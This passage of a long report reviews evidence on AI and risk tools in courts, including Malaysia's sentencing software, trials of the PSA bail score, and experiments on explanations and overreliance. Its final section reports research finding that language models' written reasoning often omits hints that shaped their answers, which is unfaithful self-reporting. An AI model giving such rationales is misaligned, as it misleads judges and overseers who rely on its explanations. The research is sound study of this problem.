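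Their lawyer, Hamid Ismail, had objected that the court should consider only the materials before it and that the software might affect its thinking, according to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020). He also invoked the constitutional guarantees of liberty and equality. According to Gempak, the magistrate replied that the tool would take data from both sides' arguments and analyse the database of past cases. The reports contain no fuller explanation than this brief system-level one. Ismail later complained to MalaysiaNow (2022) that there had been no proper consultation, that the criminal procedure code did not provide for AI, and that the recommended sentence was too harsh.

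The two recommendations look odd together because the man with one-sixteenth as much of the drug received the longer recommended sentence. Previous convictions or some other fact might explain the difference. The screen made it possible to notice the discrepancy and ask about it, but answering would have required a case-level explanation.

### Departures and appeals

The High Court later reduced Modili's sentence without explanation, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026). Lawyers therefore cannot tell whether the court objected to the tool, the recommended ten months or only the extra two months. In a 2025 case, a man with 0.07 grams appealed against a ten-month sentence that matched the tool's recommendation, arguing in part that it was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right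 sentencing principles and considered everything relevant. Much as in Wisconsin, the human reasons were adequate to support the sentence, so the court did not need to decide whether the software's figure was sound.

The judiciary began extending the tool to the rest of the country in 2021, using recommendations derived from the Borneo cases. In a Kuala Lumpur case that year, it suggested a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit for a man who had injured someone, and the magistrate fined him 1,800. The reports describe two sentences that followed the tool and two that departed from it. Four cases are too few to establish an override rate, and reporters and researchers probably noticed them because they were unusual. The cases do show that magistrates felt free to disagree with the tool, but both departures made the sentence harsher, so they don't show that the power to override protects defendants.

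The tool still appears to be in use. In July 2026, the Blavatnik School of Government listed it as nationwide and reported no rules specific to AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for judges. It is unclear how many courts use it regularly.

### Seeing the figure and seeing the method

Disclosing an output lets a defendant argue that it is wrong, but a sentence is easier to challenge this way than a forecast. Modili's lawyer could compare ten months with sentences in other drug cases without knowing anything about the software. Loomis could not do the same with a risk score of 8, because no published judgment shows what an 8 should be and nobody could yet know whether he would reoffend. A defendant therefore needs to know the method more when the output is a forecast.

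A suggested sentence is also more likely than a risk score to anchor the magistrate, because it is already in months. In Modili's case, the magistrate may have started from the suggested 10 months and added two for deterrence, or she may have reached 12 on her own. If she had recorded her own figure before seeing the suggestion, the appeal court could have told which.

Disclosing the method lets a defendant argue that the figure deserves little weight even if it looks reasonable. Malaysian magistrates on the mainland enter the offender's nationality, occupation and marital status, among other facts. A lawyer who saw only the total could only suspect that her client's nationality had increased it. If she knew that nationality had added two months, she could object that this breached the constitutional guarantee of equality.

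As with China's similar-case software, a lawyer could make good use of the list of matched cases and a second run with one fact changed. The developer would have a weak claim to keep the cases secret because they come from the courts' own records, and the lawyer could argue without a statistician's help that they differ from her client's case.

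## A published bail score and how judges depart from it

Dozens of American jurisdictions give the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, to judges who decide whether to release people before trial. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for its development, publishes the factors and their weights, so defendants can see how their scores are calculated, information that Northpointe withheld from Eric Loomis. A defendant with a copy of his criminal record can work out his own score in a few minutes. Judges still reject many of the PSA's recommendations. Because courts record who misses a hearing or gets arrested again, researchers can study whether rejecting the recommendations does any good.

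### One defendant's score

The PSA uses nine facts about a person: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier convictions for misdemeanours, felonies and violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. It produces two scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and adds a flag if the risk of a violent arrest is high. The official scoring sheet, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), lists the points for every answer.

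WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) describes a real case. Eddie Armstrong, aged 27, had a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, in May 2018. He faced charges over a fight with his fiancée, had other misdemeanour cases pending, and had missed one court date. The PSA gave him a 4 for failure to appear and a 3 for a new arrest, with no flag. The scoring sheet produces the same results if he missed that date within the past two years, had no earlier convictions, and faced a charge that the county classed as violent:

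| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | not used | 0 | not used |
| Current charge is violent | not used | not used | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One missed date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| No earlier convictions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Result | score of 4 | score of 3 | no flag |

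With the sheet, Armstrong can also see how a mistake would affect his scores. In its *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research tells staff not to count a missed hearing if the person was in custody at the time. If Armstrong had been in custody when he missed his hearing, removing the entry would cut his failure-to-appear score from 4 to 2 and leave his new-arrest score at 3. He could also see that a single earlier conviction would have triggered the violence flag.

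The manual's rules can settle some disputes about a score without statistics. Later in 2018, Armstrong missed a morning hearing that he thought was in the afternoon. He came to court the same day, and the court cancelled a planned warrant. Under the 2022 manual, a missed hearing does not count if the court withdraws the warrant on the day it issues it, so he would have a good argument for leaving this one out of any later score.

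For such a check, the defendant needs to see what the court entered about him, because different records can produce the same scores. A man with a pending charge, one missed date from three years ago and one misdemeanour conviction would also get a 4 and a 3. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the PSA printout lists the nine answers and the events in the person's record behind them.

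As a lay person, Armstrong cannot tell from the sheet whether a pending charge should count for three points. The developers chose the factors by analysing 750,000 cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and a policy analyst quoted by WisContext suspects that such tools overstate the risk in courts that now send text reminders of hearings. The national sheet also does not contain the recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release, which reflects a local decision about how much risk to accept.

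In Armstrong's case, the table recommended a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash. The court commissioner, the judicial officer who decides bail in Dane County, called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation.

### The Dane County trial

Armstrong's hearing took place during a randomised trial of the PSA that ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains the design. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and other staff calculated a score for every one. They gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. Since the last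 digit has nothing to do with the defendant, any difference between the groups that is too large for chance must come from the printout.

The main published analyses cover 1,891 people, each counted at their first arrest in the study. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judges' decisions with the recommendations in both groups, including the recommendations that the judges never saw:

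| Outcome | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout given (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Total departures | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Judges who saw the PSA recommendation agreed with it in three-quarters of cases (right-hand column), while judges who had no access to it reached the same result in 69.9%. Showing judges the recommendation added 5.6 percentage points, so it accounts for roughly one agreement in 13. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write in their 2026 review that judges who received the printout followed it 70% of the time, but that figure matches the group that did not receive it.

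Unaided judges probably agree with the score so often because they look at much the same facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines over 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For most of the magistrates, a short set of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and pending cases could reproduce at least 85% of decisions. That figure excludes decisions that no good simple model could predict, which made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. When the researchers read the records of a sample of these, they found errors in the data, charges from outside the county, or case details that the database had no field for, which a judge can consider in addition to a score.

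The overall rise in agreement also combines two opposite shifts in the use of cash bail. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the printout raised the share of people who received it from 43% to 52%. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the printout raised the share who received one from 85% to 89%. These changes almost cancelled out, so judges imposed cash bail on about 25% of people with or without the printout. An administrator who tracked only that total would have missed the printout's effect on decisions.

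The effect was larger for people with high scores. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report on the whole trial. Among people who scored 5 for a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond, which allows release without payment, when the printout was available, compared with 58% when it was not. The printout thus reduced the share of this group released on a signature bond by 13 percentage points, although the tool had supposedly changed little in the county.

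### Measuring errors nobody can see

It is harder to establish whether the printout improved decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or impose cash bail on someone who would have done neither if given a signature bond. Court records reveal only the first kind, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done with a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

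The trial solves part of this problem. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people would cause no trouble if given a signature bond. Random assignment makes this number about the same in both groups. If judges without the printout give signature bonds to 52 of those 70 people, they impose cash bail unnecessarily on the other 18. If judges with the printout give signature bonds to 53, they impose cash bail unnecessarily on 17. The difference would still be one if the true number were 75 instead of 70, so the researchers can measure how much the printout changed the number of errors without knowing how many there were.

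The first published counts for new crimes look much like this example. The share of people who received a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail fell by 0.7 percentage points. The share who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Differences this small could easily be chance. Using a slightly updated version of the data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error for missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. They also found no sign that the printout made judges better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

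The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while the judges imposed it on 25%. The researchers estimate that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judges. The researchers' analysis suggests that a judge should follow the PSA only when both scores are fairly high and it raises the violence flag.

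The final results were similar. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, and there was no significant change in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The PSA may not sort people well in Dane County, where those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail itself may also have little effect. They estimate that for about 95% of people, the type of bail made no difference to whether they appeared in court or committed a new crime.

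If the second explanation is right, the PSA's prediction is only partly relevant to the judge's decision. Imai, Shin and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if a judge releases someone without bail, not whether bail would prevent it. They distinguish people who would stay out of trouble either way, people whom only cash bail would keep out of trouble, people who would offend regardless, and people who would offend only if they had to post cash bail, perhaps because a spell in jail cost them a job. Even though the nine published weights completely explain the prediction, a judge cannot tell from a high score whether a defendant belongs to the second group or the third.

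### The same score in Utah

A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, covered 9,855 cases. Utah's judges make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They see the charges, the police officer's account, the results of their online search of the person's record and, in half the cases, the PSA.

Judges in Dane County were more lenient than the recommendations, but judges in Utah were much harsher. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who had not seen the recommendation imposed cash bail in 80% of cases, and judges who had seen it did so in 72%. The figures that Imai, Shin and colleagues report imply that judges departed from the recommendation, in either direction, in 57.7% of all cases without the score and 51.7% with it.

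The override rate in Utah was about twice that in Dane County, although the scores come from the same nine questions. A high rate could mean that judges distrust the score, or that a county's table recommends release far more readily than its judges do. But showing judges the recommendation had a similar effect in both trials, reducing departures by 5.6 points in Dane County and 6.0 points in Utah, so the override rate is a poor measure of a tool's influence.

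The published formula was also less useful to defendants in Utah at this stage, because neither they nor a lawyer could say anything before the judge decided. In Dane County, the defence lawyer could see the printout and tell the commissioner that a missed hearing should not count. A later hearing in Utah could change the decision, but a defendant who could not afford bail would have waited for it in jail.

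### Kentucky's default

Both trials tested a recommendation that judges could ignore without explanation. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores, and required judges who departed from it to record their reasons. The state used an older risk score at the time and adopted the PSA two years later.

Judges in Kentucky were already receiving risk scores when they began receiving recommendations as well in June 2011, but only for cases with scores below a cut-off, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter's summary of the research. The economist Alex Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. A judge who saw a score below the cut-off in July learned the same about the defendant's risk as she would have from that score in May, but she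 also learned what the system advised her to do.

Albright reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. If judges had previously been lenient in 50 of every 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 65 to 70. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a defendant they released went on to commit a crime. The duty to record reasons may also have contributed, because following the default took less work.

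In a 2018 article in the Minnesota Law Review, the law professor Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky's reform led to only a small increase in releases overall, and that this increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. The two findings are compatible, since a recommendation can have a large effect on marginal cases but little effect on the total. Short trials can miss this kind of fading, and a study of only the first six months would have made the reform look more effective than it was.

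An earlier paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky's judges rejected the release default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges may have had good reasons in particular cases that the data did not record, but the duty to give reasons did not prevent the overall disparity.

Protection from blame can also work against defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have helped the judges more than they improved public safety.

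### Virginia's sentencing tool

Overrides are harder to assess in sentencing than in bail, because bail judges are mainly supposed to predict behaviour and sentencing judges have other aims. In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied how judges used it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, judges often rejected the tool's advice, and its influence declined over time. An offender's age, marriage and employment predicted departures towards leniency, while being Black predicted departures towards longer sentences.

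Not all of these departures are mistakes. Young people reoffend more often, so risk tools usually give them higher risk scores. A judge may accept the forecast and still give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because she thinks him less to blame. If a researcher assesses her decision only by whether he reoffends, she will look like a bad forecaster, even though she based the shorter sentence on blame. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. Judges could defend leniency towards the young on these grounds, but no legitimate aim of sentencing would justify a longer sentence because of race.

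Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice to keep people out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges used what they saw in court to imprison the more dangerous people, the true increase in reoffending would be larger. Virginia did not randomise anything, so the study could not avoid the selective labels problem, which the Dane County trial partly avoided.

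### Which judges should override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to test individual judges. They studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. That rule removes much of the omitted payoff problem, at least for judges who obey it.

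Their method starts by holding the number of releases constant. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 get into trouble. She should be compared with an algorithm that also releases 80, choosing the people with the lowest risk scores. Comparing her with one that releases only 60 would be unfair, because a stricter policy almost always produces less trouble. If only 12 of the algorithm's 80 would get into trouble, the judge is worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

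The researchers cannot count the 12 directly, because the judge detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so other judges received similar defendants and released more of them. Among defendants with scores low enough for the algorithm to release, one judge might release 80% and see 13% of those released get into trouble, while a more lenient judge might release 90% and see 14%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 15%, or 12 of the 80. The extension beyond the most lenient judge's release rate is a guess, but the researchers tried several ways of making it and got similar results.

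On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. These judges added more noise (ε) than useful unrecorded information (U). The 10% who did better than the algorithm were only about six of the 62 judges.

The six skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They had about the same years of experience and similar politics. The only notable difference in their backgrounds was that far fewer had worked in law enforcement.

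The skilled and less skilled judges differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges attached more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's ability to pay. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, so a better explanation of how the score weighs those facts would probably not have brought the less skilled judges up to the level of the skilled ones.

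Other studies support the view that judges are noisy. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found that magistrates' rulings matched their own decisions in similar cases 76% of the time, but matched other magistrates' decisions only about 55% of the time. The county sends only its more serious misdemeanour cases to these hearings, which probably makes disagreement more common. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which New York City judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Simulations suggested that a good algorithm could cut misconduct by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct.

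These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judges did better than the recommendations. The results differ partly because the studies compare different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate constant and ask who is better at ranking defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the county's actual recommendations, which also reflect its choice of how strict to be. A tool could rank people better than a judge and still recommend cash bail too often. A county with that problem could keep the score and rewrite its table. But a new table would not help much if the PSA hardly separates high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County.

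The finding about the 90% supports limiting overrides, but it is difficult to apply. Requiring all judges to follow the algorithm would reduce pretrial misconduct on average, but it would also stop the few judges who improve on the algorithm from overriding it. A court could instead measure each judge's results, as the researchers did, and give more freedom to those who do well. This would require random assignment of cases and many cases per judge. It would also let court administrators decide which judges may disagree with a recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with judicial independence.

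### Whether judges rely too much on scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges do not over-rely on scores. They cite evidence that scores had no effect on errors in Dane County, that override rates were high in several studies, and that the tool's influence declined in Virginia. They also describe an analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

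Their conclusion is sound if over-reliance means accepting whatever the software recommends, which judges in Dane County and Utah did not do. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges would have made fewer mistakes by following the algorithm, so they relied on it too little.

The evidence is weaker on whether judges give a recommendation more influence than it deserves. The lack of change in errors does not settle this, because judges could blindly follow a tool exactly as accurate as they are and make as many errors as before. The people in Dane County who scored 5 for a new arrest are a possible example of undue influence. More of them had to post bail because of the printout, and the trial found no benefit to anyone. The Kentucky judges responded to a recommendation that contained no new information about the defendant, and the judges facing election followed recommendations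 more closely when they had most to fear from a mistake. None of this is automation bias in the usual sense, since these judges had other reasons to follow the recommendations and may have examined each case as carefully as ever.

The conclusion also rests on a few, mostly American risk tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out software that searches for cases or drafts documents. A bail score gives the judge a number from 1 to 6 and a simple recommendation. She can compare the score with nine entries in the file, and in most places she can reject the recommendation without answering to a superior. When a Chinese judge receives a range of sentences and a deviation warning, the range could anchor her, and she has a personal reason to stay close to it. The review notes that automation bias varies with workload, so results from American bail courts may not hold for a judge who closes three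 cases a day with drafts from a language model.

Courts that use those tools could find out by copying the Dane County design. A court in Kuala Lumpur, for example, could withhold the suggested sentence from the judge in a random half of cases and compare the results. It would not need access to the developer's formula.

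## Experiments on what explanations do for litigants and decision-makers

Judges in the Dane County trial received the scores and the nine answers behind them on the same printout, so the trial could not isolate the effect of the explanation. Experiments outside the courtroom can vary the explanation alone, although most use members of the public or students instead of judges. In these experiments, explanations fairly consistently make a decision seem fairer to the people it affects. The evidence that explanations help a decision-maker spot bad advice is much weaker.

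### Three ways to explain one score

Suppose a court's software scores the risk that a defendant will miss his trial. Everyone starts with 10 points. Each court date he has missed adds 10, and a pending charge adds 10. If a charge is pending, each missed date adds another 10, because the developers found the combination especially risky. The software recommends detention at 50 points or more. A man with two missed dates and a pending charge scores 10 + 20 + 10 + 20 = 60.

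One way to explain the score is to list how many points each factor contributed. The man is 50 points above the starting score, but how those points are divided depends on which factor the software counts first. If it counts the missed dates first, they add 20 and the charge then adds 30. If it counts the charge first, the charge adds 10 and the dates then add 40. A common method, Shapley values, averages the two orders and gives 30 points to the dates and 20 to the charge. These contributions add up to 50, but they don't show that the two factors add more together than they do separately. A judge who learned that the pending charge was a clerk's mistake would expect the score to fall from 60 to 40, when it would really fall to 30.

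A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result. With one missed date instead of two, the man would have scored 40 and the software would have recommended release. Removing the pending charge would also have led to release, so the explanation he receives depends on which change the developers treat as smaller. If it includes only the dates and the charge is the incorrect entry, it draws his attention away from the mistake.

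The software could also show similar past cases. For example, it might report that 12 of 20 earlier defendants with two missed dates and a pending charge failed to appear for trial. This gives the judge some evidence that the risk is real, which the other two explanations do not. But it doesn't explain how the software calculated the 60 points or why it treated those 20 people as similar. If this man missed both dates because he was in hospital, those people may be poor matches for him. Chinese judges have complained about poor matches. The legal scholar Benjamin Chen says in Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* that he and his colleague Zhiyu Li had the same trouble when they tried to find similar cases with AI.

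All three explanations of the invented score are accurate because the formula is short and known. With a complex model, software often has to estimate each input's contribution by changing the inputs and observing the output, so the explanation can be wrong even when the score is right.

### Why explained decisions seem fairer

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested how fair Americans consider human and machine judges to be. In September 2020, 1,710 people read about a man who lost his case. Depending on the version, he failed to get a refund for a camera, was refused bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions also differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

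An algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.47 points. A hearing raised it by 0.30 and an understandable decision by 0.31. Results were similar in a second study with 5,086 people and only the bail story, where an algorithm lowered the rating by 0.58 points, a hearing raised it by 0.29 and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30.

These improvements raised the perceived fairness of human and machine judges about equally, so the gap between them remained. Their combined effect was about as large as the gap, which means people would rate an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision roughly as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues also estimated why participants preferred humans. In the second study, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, while the chance to voice one's arguments accounted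 for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, but they suggest that people mostly doubted whether the algorithm would get the decision right.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found that giving reasons can narrow the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters in which a public authority refused a request for a daycare place, a university place or an asylum seeker's transfer to another city. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the fairness rating (on a scale of 1 to 7) compared with giving no reason.

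| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed "the applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria for such decisions | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Why this applicant did not succeed | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| What would have led to a different result | 0.74 | 1.10 |

Individual reasons helped automated decisions more than they helped human decisions. They reduced the gap to about 0.2 points, compared with more than 0.47 for the other letters. This may differ from the American result because the German participants read an actual reason. Chen and colleagues only told participants that the decision-maker had used a flowchart that anyone could follow, and never showed it to them.

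Both experiments concerned machines that decide alone. A machine that only advises a judge would probably seem fairer, because human oversight raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions in earlier work that Henning and Langenbach cite.

For *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (2020), Chen and Li asked people in China whom they would trust if a lawyer and an algorithm disagreed about a case. Among 1,050 internet users, 56% chose the lawyer and 26% the algorithm, although nearly 90% were interested in having a machine predict the outcome of their own disputes. The sample was mostly young and 93% urban. Chen and Li also interviewed 114 people at a legal aid clinic in Shanghai. Of the 103 who answered the question about lawyers and algorithms, 49 chose the lawyer, 20 chose the algorithm and 34 were unsure.

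People who preferred the lawyer often said they could talk to a person who would consider the whole situation. Those who preferred the algorithm thought it was more objective, or distrusted lawyers. One elderly woman believed the software because she assumed the state had approved it. None of these reasons depends on understanding how the software reached its prediction.

### Feeling fairly treated and finding an error

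An explanation can make a decision seem fairer without helping anyone challenge it. In the German experiment, the phrase about applicable regulations raised fairness ratings even though it would fit any lawful decision. When a human decided on the university place, participants rated this phrase about as fair as an individual reason. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial in *Sheppard* because the trial judge's reasons were similarly generic.

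Even the individual reasons gave applicants little to check. The daycare letter told a mother that none of the centres she had chosen had a free place. To find out whether she had been wrongly passed over, she would need to know who received the places and how the authority had ranked her. The counterfactual letter said she might have succeeded if she had considered centres further away. That could help her apply again, but it could not show that the refusal was mistaken.

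None of these studies tested whether people can find an error. An experiment could test this by giving each participant an invented record to treat as their own, basing half of the scores on a false entry, and counting how many people notice the error with each kind of explanation. In the invented example, a list that attributed 30 points to two missed dates would alert a man who had missed only one, but a display of similar past cases might not, unless it also showed what the clerk had entered about him.

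Many litigants will never look for an error. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. If a defendant does not respond, the court can give a default judgment in favour of the company claiming the debt. The researchers audited 188 cases that ended in default judgments. In 4%, a major defect, such as an expired time limit, should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less. Even an excellent explanation would have reached few of those defendants, so the errors had to be found by court staff, who spend about four minutes on each case.

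### Advice in bail-like tasks

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two laboratory experiments from 2019 in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In one, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That figure understates how often they accepted the advice, because they had no need to change predictions that already agreed with it. In the other, by Green and Chen, participants with advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false predictions of reoffending for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants its effects differed by race.

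Overall accuracy does not show whether people can recognise incorrect advice. Someone who copies every recommendation from a tool that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time without catching any of its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore describes reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

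Some new experiments still use measures that don't capture this distinction. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measures automation bias in parole decisions by how often participants agreed with the AI, but agreement would also rise if they accepted more of its correct advice.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding a written explanation to the advice raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. If participants made 60 correct decisions in every 100 without explanations, they would make 63 or 64 with them. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations probably made people somewhat more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong,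 which improves decisions when most of the advice is right.

Some participants received separate advice based on each kind of input instead of one combined recommendation. This more detailed advice improved their decisions overall, but it also made them less likely to reject wrong advice.

Worledge and colleagues also review earlier research, which is more negative. In several studies, people accepted more wrong recommendations when the software highlighted the inputs that had influenced the recommendation or explained it in ordinary prose. Explanations that let people check the recommendation against evidence did better. This may be because a list of influential factors can make a wrong answer seem justified without giving the reader anything to verify.

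### Showing the evidence

Worledge and colleagues applied this idea to default judgments. With judges and staff from the Los Angeles court, they built an assistant that checks whether a claim meets the legal requirements. A language model first extracts relevant quotations and tables from the case file. Software confirms that these appear in the file, and the model then writes its recommendation from them. For example, the assistant might list the debtor's last payment as 4 December 2022 and show the sentence on page 2 of the complaint that gives the date. The user can check the date without knowing how the model works.

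The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. In 18 reviews, the company had asked for more than it was entitled to. The aided students caught this in 17 of them, and the unaided students in 11. The aided students sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

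The experiment had no group that received recommendations without citations, so the improvement may have come mainly from the recommendations. Another experiment with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues cite, gives some evidence that citations help. Highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

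Citations also don't show what the software missed. If page 2 gives one payment date and page 40 gives another, a reader who checks only the highlighted sentence will think the date is settled. Court staff with four minutes per case would be more likely to check only that sentence than students with ten. Citations suit questions that a document can answer, such as when a payment was made, but they can't prove that a thief deserves a 14-month sentence.

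### Asking for the human's view first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes designs that explain the AI or its reliability from designs that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves. The second group includes "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick acceptance, for example by requiring users to give their own answer first. It also includes "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against the options and leaves the choice to the user.

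In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Courts that choose software by asking judges which version they prefer could therefore choose the version that protects judges least from bad advice.

Asking first also makes the influence of advice measurable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice applies to numbers, and shows how far they move:

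weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the judge in the theft case first records 9 months, then sees the recommended 14 and settles on 11, the weight given to the recommendation is (11 − 9) / (14 − 9) = 0.4. A court that recorded each judge's first and final figures could see which judges give the software almost no weight and which adopt its number.

The first answer is useful only if the judge has thought about it. A judge with a full docket could type a quick guess to reach the next screen, and the court would treat the guess as her considered view. A judge who has committed to a figure may also be reluctant to change it, even when the advice is good.

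### Reasons that language models write for their own outputs

A language model can write a fluent rationale for any recommendation, but the rationale may not reflect how the model reached it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model had used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and current ones may behave differently. The finding fits earlier work by Turpin and colleagues (2023), which Worledge and colleagues cite as showing that language models' explanations do not necessarily match how the models reached their answers.

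An unfaithful rationale could mislead a careful judge. Suppose a model recommends a 14-month sentence for a thief partly because he comes from a district with harsh sentences, but its rationale mentions only his two previous convictions. The judge checks the file, finds both convictions and is reassured. Her check was accurate but could not reveal the district's influence.

A court could test whether the rationale omits an important factor without examining the model's internal workings. It could remove one conviction and run the case again, then restore the conviction and change the district. If the recommendation stayed at 14 in the first test and fell to 11 in the second, the rationale would have left out the factor that mattered most. Such tests take many runs because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so they suit an auditor better than a judge during a hearing.

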